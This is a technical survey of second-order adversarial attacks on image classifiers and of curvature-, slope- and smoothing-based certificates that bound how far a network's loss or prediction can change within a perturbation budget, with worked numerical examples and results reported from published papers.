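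A small residual does not prove that the eigenvalue is the largest. For diag(4, 1), the vector (0, 1) has zero residual and a Rayleigh quotient of 1, but the largest eigenvalue is 4. Running the algorithm from two or three random starts and keeping the largest λ guards against this. An unconverged v can still be used for an attack, because the perturbation εv raises the pure quadratic model by exactly ½ε²λ. But λ is at most λ_max, so it cannot serve as an upper limit on the damage.

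The sign remains. Kim, Choi and Kim (2019), in *Understanding and Improving Virtual Adversarial Training*, compute the KL divergence at both +v and −v and keep the larger. For a two-class linear model with weight vector w, they show that the perturbation towards the decision boundary has the larger divergence when ε is small. The difference is approximately

⅓p₁p₂|p₁ − p₂|ε³‖w‖³.

For the small classifier at ε = 0.1, this is 0.0033, which matches the difference between the true divergences of 0.0149 and 0.0116 in the first section.

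The sign rule of Zhao and colleagues tests only the first perturbation, so it can keep the weaker sign when both signs raise the loss. An attacker who knows the label should instead compute the labelled loss at both perturbed inputs and keep the sign that gives the higher loss, which takes one more forward pass.

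## Bounding how much the loss can rise

An attack gives a lower limit on how much the loss can rise. If a perturbation within the budget raises the loss by 0.08, the worst one raises it by at least 0.08. A claim of robustness needs an upper limit that holds for every perturbation in the budget, including those that no attack has found. In the quadratic model, this upper limit depends only on g and H at the input, but bounding the real loss requires knowledge of the network throughout the ball.

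### Upper and lower bounds in the quadratic model

From the earlier sections, gᵀδ is at most ε‖g‖ and ½δᵀHδ is at most ½ε² max(λ_max, 0). Adding the two limits gives

gain ≤ ε‖g‖ + ½ε² max(λ_max, 0).

Any perturbation within the budget gives a lower bound. The gradient attack and the eigenvector attack, with the better sign, give

gain ≥ ε‖g‖ + ½ε² gᵀHg/‖g‖² and gain ≥ ε|gᵀv₁| + ½ε²λ_max.

When λ_max is not negative, the upper bound is tight exactly when g is zero or a leading eigenvector, because the same perturbation then maximises both terms. The gradient attack can also be optimal when Hg = θg for some smaller eigenvalue θ, since the optimality conditions hold with μ = θ + ‖g‖/ε as long as this μ is at least λ_max. This is why the gradient attack was exactly optimal for the two-output network up to ε = 0.0125.

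For H = diag(4, 1) and g = (0.6, 0.8), the upper bound on the rise in loss is 0.12 at ε = 0.1 and 3 at ε = 1. The exact maximum rises are 0.1115 and 2.69.

If H has no negative eigenvalue, the gradient attack gains at least ε‖g‖ and the eigenvector attack at least ½ε²λ_max. The upper bound is the sum of these two amounts, so the better attack reaches at least half of it. This guarantee holds for the Fisher matrix F, but it can fail when H has negative eigenvalues. With H = diag(4, −10), g = (0, 1) and ε = 0.2, the gradient attack gains nothing and the eigenvector attack gains 0.08. The best possible gain is 0.116, which is less than half the upper bound of 0.28.

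### The dual formula

A sharper bound comes from adding a term that is never negative inside the ball. Take any μ ≥ 0 that is larger than λ_max. For every δ within the budget, ½μ(ε² − ‖δ‖²) is at least zero, so

gᵀδ + ½δᵀHδ ≤ ½με² + gᵀδ − ½δᵀ(μI − H)δ.

The right-hand side has a single peak, at δ = (μI − H)⁻¹g. Its height there bounds the gain:

gain ≤ ½gᵀ(μI − H)⁻¹g + ½με².

Minimizing this expression over μ gives the exact maximum gain. Its derivative is ½(ε² − ‖(μI − H)⁻¹g‖²), which is zero when μ solves the secular equation. At that μ, the expression equals ½(με² + gᵀδ), the gain of the optimal perturbation. In the hard case, the bound approaches the exact gain as μ decreases to λ_max. If the optimal perturbation uses less than the full budget, the minimum is at μ = 0.

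Every allowed μ gives a valid bound, so the formula is useful even without the best μ. When λ_max is not negative, μ = λ_max + ‖g‖/ε gives a bound at least as tight as the simple one above. In the example with ε = 1, this μ is 5 and the bound is 2.76, close to the exact value of 2.69.

The bound is invalid if μ is below λ_max. At μ = 3.5, for example, the formula gives 1.52, but the eigenvector attack raises the loss by 2.60. Power iteration and Lanczos iteration approach λ_max from below, so μ needs a safety margin if it is based on their estimates.

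### The smallest perturbation that raises the loss by c

The same inequalities answer the reverse question. A perturbation of length ε can raise the model by c only if ε‖g‖ + ½ε²λ_max ≥ c, which sets a minimum length. A step along v₁ certainly raises it by c once ε|gᵀv₁| + ½ε²λ_max ≥ c. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa*, solve both quadratic equations. For λ = λ_max > 0, the smallest sufficient length ε_c satisfies

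(‖g‖/λ)(√(1 + 2λc/‖g‖²) − 1) ≤ ε_c ≤ (|gᵀv₁|/λ)(√(1 + 2λc/(gᵀv₁)²) − 1).

With ‖g‖ = 1, λ_max = 4, gᵀv₁ = 0.6 and c = 0.5, the lower bound on the minimum perturbation length is (√5 − 1)/4 ≈ 0.309 and the upper bound is 0.15 × (√12.11 − 1) ≈ 0.372. If the other eigenvalue is 1, as in the running example, the exact minimum is 0.340 and the gradient attack needs a length of 0.363. Without curvature, the minimum would be c/‖g‖ = 0.5.

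Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues also give simpler versions of the bounds, c/‖g‖ − 2λc²/‖g‖³ and c/|gᵀv₁|. These are −1.5 and 0.833 in the example, so the full formulas are worth the extra effort. If gᵀv₁ is zero, the upper bound becomes √(2c/λ). If every eigenvalue is negative, the quadratic model may peak before it has risen by c, in which case there is no solution.

The two bounds differ by at most a factor of ‖g‖/|gᵀv₁|, the reciprocal of the cosine between the gradient and v₁. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues measured this cosine on 1,000 CIFAR-10 test images in 2018. It averaged 0.43 for an ordinary network and 0.90 after they fine-tuned the network on adversarial examples. For an image with the average cosine, the bounds therefore differ by at most a factor of 2.3 in the ordinary network and 1.11 in the fine-tuned one.

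### The error of the quadratic model

All of these bounds concern the model. To transfer them to the real loss, suppose that the Hessian changes at a limited rate inside the ball, so that ‖H(x + δ) − H(x)‖ ≤ ρ‖δ‖ for some constant ρ. A Hessian with this property is Lipschitz continuous. Taylor's formula with an integral remainder gives

ℓ(x + δ) − ℓ(x) = gᵀδ + ∫₀¹ (1 − t) δᵀH(x + tδ)δ dt.

Replacing H(x + tδ) with H(x) under the integral gives the quadratic model. This changes the integrand by at most (1 − t)tρ‖δ‖³, and the integral of (1 − t)t from 0 to 1 is 1/6, so the model's error is at most ρε³/6 anywhere in the ball. Adding ρε³/6 to any upper bound on the model gives an upper bound on the actual rise in loss.

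For the small classifier in the first section, ρ is about 12.0. At ε = 0.1, the error bound is 0.0020, and the quadratic model's actual error at the gradient attack is 0.0018. At ε = 1, the bound is 2.0 and the actual error is 1.0, which is more than half of what the quadratic model predicts.

Finding ρ for a deep network is difficult. *Hierarchical End-to-End Taylor Bounds for Complete Neural Network Verification* (2026) presents an algorithm for computing an upper bound on ρ, which it describes as the first tractable one. The method combines constants layer by layer and applies to fully connected networks in which the activation function and its first two derivatives are Lipschitz continuous.

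The error term also limits how much an attacker loses by attacking the model instead of the network. Let δ_Q be the best perturbation for the model and δ_A the best for the real loss. Tsiligkaridis and Roberts (2020), in *Second Order Optimization for Adversarial Robustness and Interpretability*, prove that the real losses at these two points differ by at most

2ε‖g‖ + 2ε²‖H‖ + ε³M/3,

where M bounds the third derivatives over the ball. They assume that the loss has three continuous derivatives, which excludes ReLU networks.

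Their proof never uses the fact that δ_Q is optimal for the model, so the inequality holds for any two perturbations in the ball. Using that fact removes the first two terms. The model's value at δ_A cannot exceed its value at δ_Q, so the difference in real loss can come only from the two model errors:

0 ≤ ℓ(x + δ_A) − ℓ(x + δ_Q) ≤ ρε³/3.

For the small classifier at ε = 0.1, the published bound is 0.176, more than twice the largest possible rise in loss, while the sharper bound is 0.004. Tsiligkaridis and Roberts conclude that quadratic attacks should work best on networks with small gradients and curvature. The sharper bound instead depends on how fast the curvature changes, so a loss that is exactly quadratic has no gap, even if it is strongly curved.

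### Why λ_max at one input certifies nothing

Even exact values of g and H at x do not limit the loss elsewhere in the ball. Suppose we add to the loss a smooth bump that is zero within 0.01 of x and reaches a height of 10 at a distance of 0.05. The values of g and H at x stay the same, but a perturbation within a budget of 0.1 can now raise the loss by 10.

The small classifier shows the same problem without any artificial bump. It has two classes, so it misclassifies the input once the loss exceeds ln 2 = 0.693, a rise of c = 0.566. Since g is parallel to v₁, the lower and upper bounds of Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues on the length of the smallest sufficient perturbation are both 0.468. The actual distance to the boundary is 0.4, so someone who used the lower bound as a certificate would declare the input safe at lengths between 0.4 and 0.468, where an attack succeeds.

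A certificate is valid only if its constant holds throughout the ball. The table compares the options for this classifier, using constants that hold for all inputs.

| Information about the loss | Radius | Valid certificate? |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient and λ_max at x | 0.468 | No |
| Largest slope anywhere (5) | 0.113 | Yes |
| Gradient at x, largest curvature anywhere (6.25) | 0.341 | Yes |
| Gradient and λ_max at x, ρ = 12.0 | 0.396 | Yes |

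The third row follows from Taylor's formula. If no eigenvalue of the Hessian exceeds κ ≥ 0 at any point in the ball, the integral is at most ½κε², and so

ℓ(x + δ) − ℓ(x) ≤ ε‖g‖ + ½κε².

This is the simple bound from the model with κ in place of λ_max, and it holds for the real loss. *Efficiently Training Low-Curvature Neural Networks* (2022) gives both a rigorous inequality, which uses the largest curvature in the ball, and a "quadratic approximation" of it, which substitutes the curvature at x and is therefore not a guaranteed bound.

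### Certificates from curvature over the whole ball

Published certificates usually apply this argument to logits instead of the loss. Let m be the margin, the logit of the correct class minus that of a wrong class, and let κ limit the absolute curvature of m. The wrong class cannot overtake the correct one within the radius

r = (√(‖∇m‖² + 2κm) − ‖∇m‖)/κ.

The certified radius is the smallest r over all wrong classes. The formula for r comes from *Compositional Curvature Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (Entesari, Sharifi and Fazlyab, 2024). The small classifier's margin is linear, so κ is 0 and the formula tends to m/‖∇m‖ = 0.4, the exact distance. Working with the loss was less accurate because softmax and the logarithm added curvature.

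*Second-Order Provable Defenses against Adversarial Attacks* (Singla and Feizi, 2020) had earlier applied the dual formula to non-quadratic functions. In the present notation, the attacker maximises −m. Adding ½μ(ε² − ‖δ‖²) with μ ≥ κ makes the objective concave, so gradient steps can find its global maximum, which is an upper bound on −m in the ball. If the maximiser has length exactly ε, the added term is zero and the perturbation is provably the worst one. This can happen only if the gradient at the solution has length at least κε, so the method needs a small budget or a small curvature bound.

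The bound κ comes from the weights. In a network with one hidden layer, the Hessian of the margin is WᵀDW, where W holds the first-layer weights and D is diagonal. Each entry of D is an output weight times the second derivative of the activation function. For a sigmoid, the second derivative lies between −0.096 and 0.096. Replacing every entry of D with its largest possible value gives a fixed matrix whose leading eigenvalue limits the curvature at every input. Singla and Feizi compute this eigenvalue by power iteration.

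Entesari and colleagues prove that if a map with slope at most a and curvature at most b is followed by one with slope at most A and curvature at most B, the combined map has curvature at most Ab + Ba². Applying this rule layer by layer bounds the curvature of a deep network. For ten layers, each with slope at most 2 and curvature at most 1, the bound is 523,776. If each slope is at most 1 instead, the bound is only 10. The actual curvature may be far below the bound because the rule combines the worst cases of every layer, so certificates for deep networks are weak unless training controls the slopes or the curvature.

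### What the certificates achieved

Singla and Feizi's measurements from 2020 show the effect of depth. They certified sigmoid networks with 1,024 units per hidden layer on 150 correctly classified MNIST images. They compared their method with CROWN, which encloses each activation function between straight lines. The table gives mean certified radii for ordinary networks and for networks trained with a small penalty on κ.

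| Layers | Ordinary, curvature | Ordinary, CROWN | Penalty, curvature | Penalty, CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.485 | 0.284 | 0.847 | 0.325 |
| 3 | 0.069 | 0.246 | 1.078 | 0.398 |
| 4 | 0.005 | 0.195 | 1.053 | 0.406 |

For ordinary networks, the curvature certificate shrank about a hundredfold from two layers to four. At a budget of 0.5, it covered 54% of the images for the two-layer network and none for the deeper networks. With the penalty, it covered 84% to 90% at all three depths.

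The test for provably worst perturbations followed the same pattern. At the same budget, it succeeded on 5% of images for an ordinary two-layer network and on none for deeper ones. With somewhat stronger penalties, it succeeded on every image at every depth, and clean accuracy fell by 0.5 to 3 percentage points.

By default, Singla and Feizi certify an image only against the wrong class with the highest logit. This does not rule out every attack, because the boundary with another class may be closer. In the three-class example from the section on matrices, the boundary with the most probable wrong class is 2.30 away, while the boundary with the least probable class is 0.9 away. A full certificate has to check every wrong class, as Entesari and colleagues' formula does.

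Bounding curvature in a small ball instead of everywhere can enlarge the certified radius. Singla and Feizi alternated between computing a certified radius and recomputing the curvature bound κ inside a ball of that radius. This raised the mean certified radius from 0.501 to 0.585 for an ordinary two-layer sigmoid network, but they found no significant improvement for deeper networks. A local κ is valid only inside its ball, so the final certified radius can't exceed the radius of the last ball.

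Entesari and colleagues also use a one-sided local bound, which limits how much the gradient at other points can differ from the gradient at x and ignores differences between pairs of other points. For a fully connected six-layer network on CIFAR-10 with 62.1% clean accuracy, they certified 52.1% of test images at a budget of 36/255 ≈ 0.14, 40.8% at twice that budget and 29.2% at three times. They certified no images at any of the three budgets for the same architecture without curvature control.

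The curvature bound can also prove that an attack succeeds. If ‖∇m‖² ≥ 2κm, a gradient step on the margin of length

(‖∇m‖ − √(‖∇m‖² − 2κm))/κ

is certain to reach the boundary, even if curvature opposes it as much as κ allows. With ‖∇m‖ = 1, κ = 4 and m = 0.1, the distance to the boundary therefore lies between 0.085 and 0.138.

Entesari and colleagues applied both bounds to another six-layer network, with 56.19% clean accuracy, at a budget of 36/255. They certified 47.16% of the images as safe and proved that attacks exist for 645 of the 10,000, so these certificates put the true accuracy under attack between 47.16% and 49.74%. Their PGD attack lowers the upper limit to 48.46%, because each successful attack also proves that one exists. The attack certificates did not improve on PGD here, but they remove the need to run it on some images.

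### Slope certificates as the alternative

The more common certificate uses slope alone. If L limits the slope of the margin everywhere, the class cannot change within m/L. A curvature certificate gives a larger radius when

κ < 2L(L − ‖∇m‖)/m,

which is a rearrangement of a condition in Entesari and colleagues. With L = 5, ‖∇m‖ = 1 and m = 0.5, the slope certificate is 0.1. A curvature bound of 4 gives 0.309, and curvature remains the better choice up to κ = 80. If the network is already as steep at x as anywhere else, curvature information adds nothing.

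Slope certificates have scaled much further. The networks that Entesari and colleagues certified on CIFAR-10 have at most four million parameters, whereas *LipNeXt* (2026) extends slope certificates to models with billions. Multiplying the slopes of the layers in an ordinary network gives a very loose value of L, but LipNeXt's architecture allows a tight one. According to *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026), a review of ten years of such work, certification takes only as much compute as one forward pass when L is known. Feed-forward networks made of standard layers other than attention always have a finite L, but its value is unknown after ordinary training.

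### Why kinks defeat the curvature argument

A curvature bound requires a gradient that changes gradually, but the gradient of a ReLU network jumps at its kinks. Setting κ = 0 because the logits have zero Hessian away from the kinks would treat the whole network as linear.

For the earlier one-input network with margin 2 − 3 max(x, 0), the certified radius at x = −0.01 would then be infinite, although the boundary is only 0.68 away. Taylor's formula fails here because the slope changes abruptly at x = 0, where the second derivative does not exist.

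Replacing max(x, 0) with ln(1 + exp(βx))/β, which approaches it as β grows, smooths the kink and makes the formula usable again. The curvature of the margin is then at most 3β/4, so the certified radius shrinks as β grows. It is 0.22 for β = 100 and 0.023 for β = 10,000, although the boundary has hardly moved. A slope certificate still gives a radius of 2/3, almost the exact distance to the boundary, because the slope never exceeds 3.

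Entesari and colleagues need only a Lipschitz continuous gradient, so their method covers the exponential linear unit, whose first derivative is continuous even though its second derivative jumps. For ReLU networks with one hidden layer, Singla and Feizi construct a quadratic function that lies below the margin everywhere and certify that function instead.

### A bound that needs only one derivative

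Qin and colleagues avoid the Hessian by measuring directly how far the loss departs from its linear approximation. They define

γ(ε, x) = max |ℓ(x + δ) − ℓ(x) − gᵀδ|,

with the maximum over all δ in the budget. The triangle inequality then gives |ℓ(x + δ) − ℓ(x)| ≤ |gᵀδ| + γ. Under an L2 budget, the loss can therefore rise by at most ε‖g‖ + γ. The argument requires only that the loss is differentiable at x, so kinks elsewhere do no harm. If all Hessian eigenvalues in the ball lie between −κ and κ, then γ is at most ½κε², and the bound is at least as good as the one from curvature.

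Computing γ requires solving another maximisation problem as hard as the original. Qin and colleagues estimated it with 50 steps of PGD. An incomplete search underestimates γ, so the resulting number is useful as a diagnostic but doesn't guarantee an upper bound on how much the loss can rise.

In 2019 experiments on CIFAR-10, γ clearly separated the classifiers that resisted attack from those that did not. The classifiers were trained on adversarial examples from PGD attacks of different lengths, which changed each input value by at most 8/255. Training with one or two PGD steps gave a γ of around 10 and 0% accuracy under the strongest attack tested. Training with four or more steps gave a γ of around 0.1 and about 46% accuracy. Guessing uniformly among ten classes gives a loss of 2.3, so a γ of 10 means the linear prediction of the loss can be completely wrong inside the ball.

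They also prove that a small γ limits the gradient term. Their proof compares gᵀδ with the Fisher matrix, and a slightly sharper version of that step gives a useful bound of its own. Let p be the probability of the correct class. To first order, gᵀδ is the average change of the logits minus the change of the correct one, and δᵀFδ is the variance of those changes. If a value with probability p lies at a distance d from the mean, the variance is at least d²p/(1 − p). Hence

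‖g‖ ≤ √((1 − p)λ_max(F)/p).

Qin and colleagues have 1 in the numerator instead of 1 − p. The sharper inequality, with 1 − p, is an equality when there are two classes. A ReLU network has H = F away from its kinks, so p and λ_max are enough to bound the quadratic model's gain by ε√((1 − p)λ_max/p) + ½ε²λ_max. Like every bound on the quadratic model, this one doesn't account for how the loss changes beyond the nearest kink.

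### Certificates for smoothed regression

Randomized smoothing replaces a network's output with its average over inputs with added Gaussian noise. This smooths out kinks and limits curvature everywhere for any network, which makes certificates possible for ReLU networks. The certificates apply to the averaged predictor, not the original network.

Zhang and Frank (2026), in *Higher-Order Certified Robustness for Regression*, use this for networks that predict a single number. Let σ be the standard deviation of the noise in each input, V the variance of the network's output under the noise, and G the length of the smoothed predictor's gradient at x. They look for the function that moves the smoothed prediction furthest while having the same V and G. The largest shift under a perturbation of length R is

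RG + √(V − σ²G²) · √(exp(R²/σ²) − 1 − R²/σ²).

For small R, this is approximately RG + ½R²√(2(V − σ²G²))/σ². It has the same form as ε‖g‖ + ½κε², but its curvature limit comes from the noise instead of the weights. The certified radius is the R at which the shift reaches the tolerated error.

If only V is known, the radius for a tolerance τ is σ√(ln(1 + τ²/V)). With σ = 0.5, V = 0.04 and τ = 0.175, the radius is 0.377. If G = 0.1 is also known, the radius rises to 0.452.

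Zhang and Frank tested a stronger version that also uses the mean prediction and the known range of outputs. They compared it with a version that omits the gradient and with α-smoothing, an earlier method that uses only the probability of an acceptable output. Each test used 100 images, and each method used the noise level that gave it the largest mean radius.

| Task and tolerance | With gradient | Without gradient | α-smoothing |
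|---|---|---|---|
| Rotation of a digit, 10° | 0.210 | 0.090 | 0.120 |
| Age from a face, 6 years | 2.152 | 1.651 | 0.817 |

Using the gradient more than doubled the radius in the first task and increased it by 30% in the second. Earlier work on classifiers found less benefit. *Higher-Order Certification for Randomized Smoothing* (2020) derives a certified L2 radius from a smoothed classifier's value and gradient. *Tight Second-Order Certificates for Randomized Smoothing* (2020) explains that the gradient helps only a little because, even when it is zero, the input could in the worst case lie between two adversarial regions.

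The regression certificates are statistical, because Zhang and Frank estimate V and G from noisy samples and use confidence intervals that are exact only as the number of samples approaches infinity. When they attacked the smoothed rotation predictor with PGD, they violated the tolerance for 82 of the 100 images, with perturbations whose lengths averaged 3.4 times the certified radius. For two of these images, the attack succeeded inside the certified radius, in one case at 39% of it. They attribute both failures to sampling error, and two in 100 is within the failure rate they allowed. A user who needs a guarantee for a particular input would have to take more samples and demand a higher confidence level.

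## Attacking single inputs and checking the result

The eigenvalue calculation only suggests a direction. A few forward passes through the real network show what a step in that direction does.

The three-class example from the section on matrices illustrates the checks. Class 1 is correct, and the probabilities of the three classes are 0.90, 0.09 and 0.01. The logit of class 2 rises with slope 1 along the first input, and the logit of class 3 rises with slope 5 along the second. The table gives the results for a budget of 1.

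| Perturbation | Rise in the quadratic model | Rise in the true loss | Class afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient attack | 0.162 | 0.206 | 1 |
| Eigenvector attack, +v₁ | 0.171 | 0.904 | 3 |
| Eigenvector attack, −v₁ | 0.076 | −0.007 | 1 |
| Gradient attack, three iterations | 0.176 | 0.906 | 3 |

### Five checks

The sign of the eigenvector v₁ is arbitrary, so the first step is to compute the true loss at x + εv₁ and x − εv₁ and keep the perturbation with the higher loss. The quadratic model can't replace this test. In the example, it predicts that the loss rises for both signs, but −v₁ slightly lowers the true loss. The test should also use the same perturbation length as the attack. The algorithm of Zhao and colleagues tests the sign with a vector of length 1, but a step that raises the loss at that distance may lower it closer to the input. *Canonical foliations of neural networks*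 (Tron, Couellan and Puechmorel, 2022) compares both signs and keeps the one that makes the original class less probable. The training algorithm of Wei and colleagues has no sign test, so whether the loss rises or falls depends on the sign that the eigenvalue solver happens to return.

The attacker then clips every value to the valid range, usually 0 to 1. Clipping never lengthens the perturbation, because x lies in the range, but it can remove most of the effect. If the two inputs in the example are pixels with values 0.1 and 0.6, the second can rise by only 0.4, which cuts the gain of the eigenvector attack from 0.904 to 0.060. The gain of the gradient attack drops only from 0.206 to 0.174, so it becomes the better attack. Clipping can also change which sign is better, since a white pixel can only get darker, so the attacker needs to repeat the sign test on the clipped images. If the attacker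 has to save the image as an 8-bit file, they also need to round the values to the 256 available levels before any further test.

The next step is to divide the actual rise in the loss by the predicted one. A ratio near 1 means that the quadratic model is accurate at this distance. *Trust Region Based Adversarial Attack on Neural Networks* (Yao, Gholami and colleagues, 2018) builds this ratio into an iterated attack, which typically enlarges the next step's radius when the ratio exceeds 0.9 and shrinks it when the ratio falls below 0.5. For the eigenvector attack in the table, the ratio is 5.3. The model predicts almost the same rise for the gradient and eigenvector attacks, yet the true rises differ more than fourfold. A ratio above 1 means that the attack raises the loss more than predicted, so a limit based on λ_max may be too low. Here the simple upper bound ε‖g‖ + ½ε²λ_max is 0.227,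 and the true rise is four times as large.

The next step is to check whether the predicted class has changed. Fooling rates from different papers may have different denominators. Balda and colleagues count only images that the network classified correctly before the attack, whereas Tron and colleagues divide by the total number of points. If a network classifies 80% of images correctly and an attack changes its prediction for half of those, the fooling rate is 50% by the first definition, but that half is only 40% of all images.

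The final check is to compare the result with the gradient attack and a strong iterated attack at the same ε. In the example, the eigenvector attack easily beats a single gradient step. But an iterated attack that recomputes the gradient at each new point and rescales it to length 1 raises the loss by 0.206, 0.741 and 0.906 after one, two and three gradient evaluations. The third result is slightly better than the eigenvector attack's. Computing the Fisher matrix exactly also takes three backward passes here, one per class, so the eigenvector attack has no advantage with the same number of backward passes.

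According to *AttackBench* (2024), each new attack appears to outperform its predecessors, but the experiments use different settings and different numbers of forward and backward passes. The benchmark gives every attack the same maximum number of queries and measures how close each one comes to the optimal solution.

### Why a higher loss can leave the class unchanged

Cross-entropy depends only on the probability p of the correct class, but the network's decision also depends on how the remaining probability is distributed. If the loss is below ln 2, p is above one half and the network is right. If the loss is above ln K, where K is the number of classes, p is below 1/K, so another class is more probable and the network is wrong. Between these limits, the loss alone doesn't show whether the network is right. This range runs from 0.69 to 2.30 for ten classes and from 0.69 to 6.91 for 1,000.

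Suppose a perturbation lowers the correct class's probability, p, to 0.28 and leaves each of nine wrong classes at 0.08. The prediction is still correct, although the cross-entropy loss is 1.27. Another perturbation lowers p only to 0.49 but gives a single wrong class 0.51, which makes the prediction wrong with a loss of 0.71. An attack that maximises cross-entropy would choose the first, so an attacker who wants a misclassification should instead maximise the largest wrong logit minus the correct one, as Qin and colleagues did.

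KL divergence is an even less reliable guide, because it also increases when the network becomes more confident in the right answer. In the small two-class classifier from the first section, moving the input 0.5 away from the decision boundary raises the probability of the correct class from 0.881 to 0.989. The KL divergence is 0.18, but no step in that direction would change the class. A step of the same length towards the boundary does change it, with a divergence of 0.55. The quadratic model predicts a divergence of 0.33 for both steps.

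Wei and colleagues propose the Fisher eigenvector as a remedy for pseudo-attacks because it changes the whole distribution of probabilities. With two classes, however, the eigenvector attack with the better sign is identical to the gradient attack, so it produces the same pseudo-attacks. With more than two classes it may produce fewer, but confirming this requires the class check.

Regression has no decision boundary to cross, so, as Balda and colleagues point out, an attacker only has to make the output change as much as possible. To first order, perturbing the input along the leading eigenvector of JᵀJ does this.

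### The eigenvector against the gradient in 2018

Zhao and colleagues compared the two one-step attacks most directly. They attacked LeNet-5 (a small convolutional network) on MNIST, the shortened VGG network on CIFAR-10, and ResNet-152 on ImageNet. For each image and each direction, they used binary search to find the shortest perturbation that changed the class.

| Dataset | Mean shortest length, gradient | Mean shortest length, eigenvector | Fooling rate, gradient | Fooling rate, eigenvector |
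|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 2.11 | 1.80 | 94.98% | 95.68% |
| CIFAR-10 | 1.11 | 1.06 | 95.21% | 97.85% |
| ImageNet | 0.48 | 0.47 | 100% | 100% |

The eigenvector attack needed a 15% shorter perturbation on MNIST, 5% on CIFAR-10 and 2% on ImageNet. The ImageNet difference is at most one unit in the last digit that Zhao and colleagues report, and they give no standard errors for these means. On CIFAR-10, a difference of 0.05 spread evenly over the image is about a quarter of a grey level per value. Zhao and colleagues conclude that eigenvectors characterise robustness better than gradients do, but their results support only a modest advantage on MNIST and show practically none on ImageNet.

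The pattern fits the theory. The eigenvector attack's advantage over the gradient attack grows with the budget, so it should help most on MNIST, where the perturbations are longest. Singla and colleagues' result for confident ReLU networks with many classes also suggests that the two attacks' directions nearly coincide on ImageNet. The three experiments differ in network, image size and number of classes, so they can't separate these explanations.

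The eigenvector attack moves each image along a single direction, and for about 4% of the MNIST images, the search found no length along that direction that changed the class. To fool 90% of all images with one common length, the attack needed 2.1 on MNIST, 1.4 on CIFAR-10 and 0.7 on ImageNet. The CIFAR-10 and ImageNet values are well above the mean lengths for those datasets.

When an ImageNet perturbation of length 0.47 is spread evenly over the image, the change to each pixel is too small to store in an 8-bit file, so these results apply to an attacker who can feed real numbers directly to the network.

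Zhao and colleagues also iterated both attacks, recomputing the eigenvector at each step. They plotted misclassification against the number of iterations. This comparison favours the eigenvector attack because each of its iterations takes several backward passes, while each iteration of the gradient attack takes one.

### Does λ_max predict the shortest perturbation?

Zhao and colleagues plotted the length of the shortest successful perturbation against the logarithm of λ_max for 800 random images from MNIST and CIFAR-10. The length fell roughly linearly as the logarithm rose. They interpret this as evidence that the eigenvalue measures local vulnerability.

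The confidence of the network could produce the same line. With two classes, λ_max = p₁p₂‖∇s‖², where s is the difference between the logits. When the network is confident, p₁p₂ is approximately exp(−s), so s ≈ 2 ln‖∇s‖ − ln λ_max. Dividing by the slope gives the first-order distance to the boundary:

s/‖∇s‖ ≈ (2 ln‖∇s‖ − ln λ_max)/‖∇s‖.

For images with the same slope, this is a straight line in ln λ_max. With a slope of 5, each tenfold increase in λ_max shortens the distance by 0.46. The eigenvalue then adds no information about the distance beyond what s gives. Showing that it does add information would require comparing images of equal confidence, or testing whether λ_max predicts the shortest perturbation better than s/‖∇s‖ does.

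### Transfer between networks

An attacker without access to a network can compute a perturbation on another network and hope that it also fools the first. Zhao and colleagues tested this on MNIST with ε = 2.0 and four networks, each more than 99% accurate. Two were ordinary LeNet and VGG networks. For the other two, they replaced the ReLU units with smoother exponential linear units and trained on images perturbed by the gradient attack. The table gives the fooling rates of the eigenvector attack in percent.

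| Tested on | Crafted on LeNet | Crafted on VGG | Crafted on robust LeNet | Crafted on robust VGG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet | 100 | 62.0 | 88.5 | 82.2 |
| VGG | 53.6 | 100 | 76.9 | 74.5 |
| Robust LeNet | 27.9 | 17.8 | 100 | 90.0 |
| Robust VGG | 15.1 | 29.2 | 94.2 | 100 |

Perturbations crafted on the ordinary networks fooled the robust ones 22.5% of the time on average, while those crafted on the robust networks fooled the ordinary ones 80.5% of the time. This suggests that an attacker should choose a robust network as the substitute. The cause of the asymmetry is unclear. Zhao and colleagues suggest that adversarial training may be less specific to the eigenvector attack because the attack uses only one subspace. Their robust networks also differ from the ordinary ones in both training and activation function, so either could matter. The gradient attack may show the same asymmetry,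 but the table has no results for it.

The 100% entries on the diagonal are surprising because, in the earlier experiment, the one-step attack needed a length of 2.1 to fool 90% of MNIST images, so it should not fool all of them at 2.0. The table may count only perturbations that fooled the network used to compute them. If so, the other entries overstate how often an arbitrary attack transfers.

### What the optimality theorem proves

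Zhao and colleagues support their attack with a theorem stating that a sufficiently small perturbation along v₁ is "optimal", by which they mean, unusually, that the network preserves its length. They measure the length of a perturbation δ at the input by δᵀFδ and the length of the resulting change in the probabilities, Jδ, by (Jδ)ᵀdiag(1/p)Jδ.

Recall that the theorem assumes an invertible JJᵀ, which no softmax network has. In the small classifier, the gradient of the first probability is (0.315, 0.420) and the gradient of the second is its negative, so

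JJᵀ = 0.276 × [[1, −1], [−1, 1]],

which has determinant zero. Leaving out one probability fixes this in most cases, provided that the gradients of the other K − 1 are linearly independent. They cannot be independent if, for example, the last hidden layer has fewer than K − 1 units. The attack itself doesn't need the assumption. As long as λ_max is positive, v₁ still maximises the quadratic form.

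Even the repaired theorem does not justify preferring v₁. The Fisher matrix is F = Jᵀdiag(1/p)J, so the two lengths are equal by definition for every δ. The proof uses only the fact that v₁ is perpendicular to every direction that F maps to zero. The same is true of every other eigenvector with a nonzero eigenvalue, and of the loss gradient, which is one of the vectors from which F is built. The gradient attack is therefore "optimal" in this sense too. The Rayleigh quotient does support choosing v₁, because it shows that v₁ maximises the KL divergence to second order, but this is a weaker claim than saying it causes the most misclassifications.

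### Autoencoders and colourisation

In 2018, Balda and colleagues tested the eigenvector of JᵀJ on an autoencoder that compresses MNIST digits by 96% and then reconstructs them. They measured output quality by peak signal-to-noise ratio, which compares the largest possible pixel value with the mean squared error, so a drop of 10 decibels means a tenfold increase in that error. Averaged over 20 random images, the single eigenvector step was competitive with attacks that linearise the loss repeatedly. Twenty images are enough to show a large difference from random noise, but not to rank two similar attacks.

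The autoencoder's compression helps explain why random noise has so little effect here. If the code in the middle is 4% of the size of the 784-number input, it has about 31 numbers, so JᵀJ has at most about 31 nonzero eigenvalues. In the linear approximation, a step along the top eigenvector then causes at least 784/31 ≈ 25 times (14 decibels) more squared output error than the average for random noise of the same length. Balda and colleagues observed that the autoencoder could remove random noise but failed on their adversarial perturbations.

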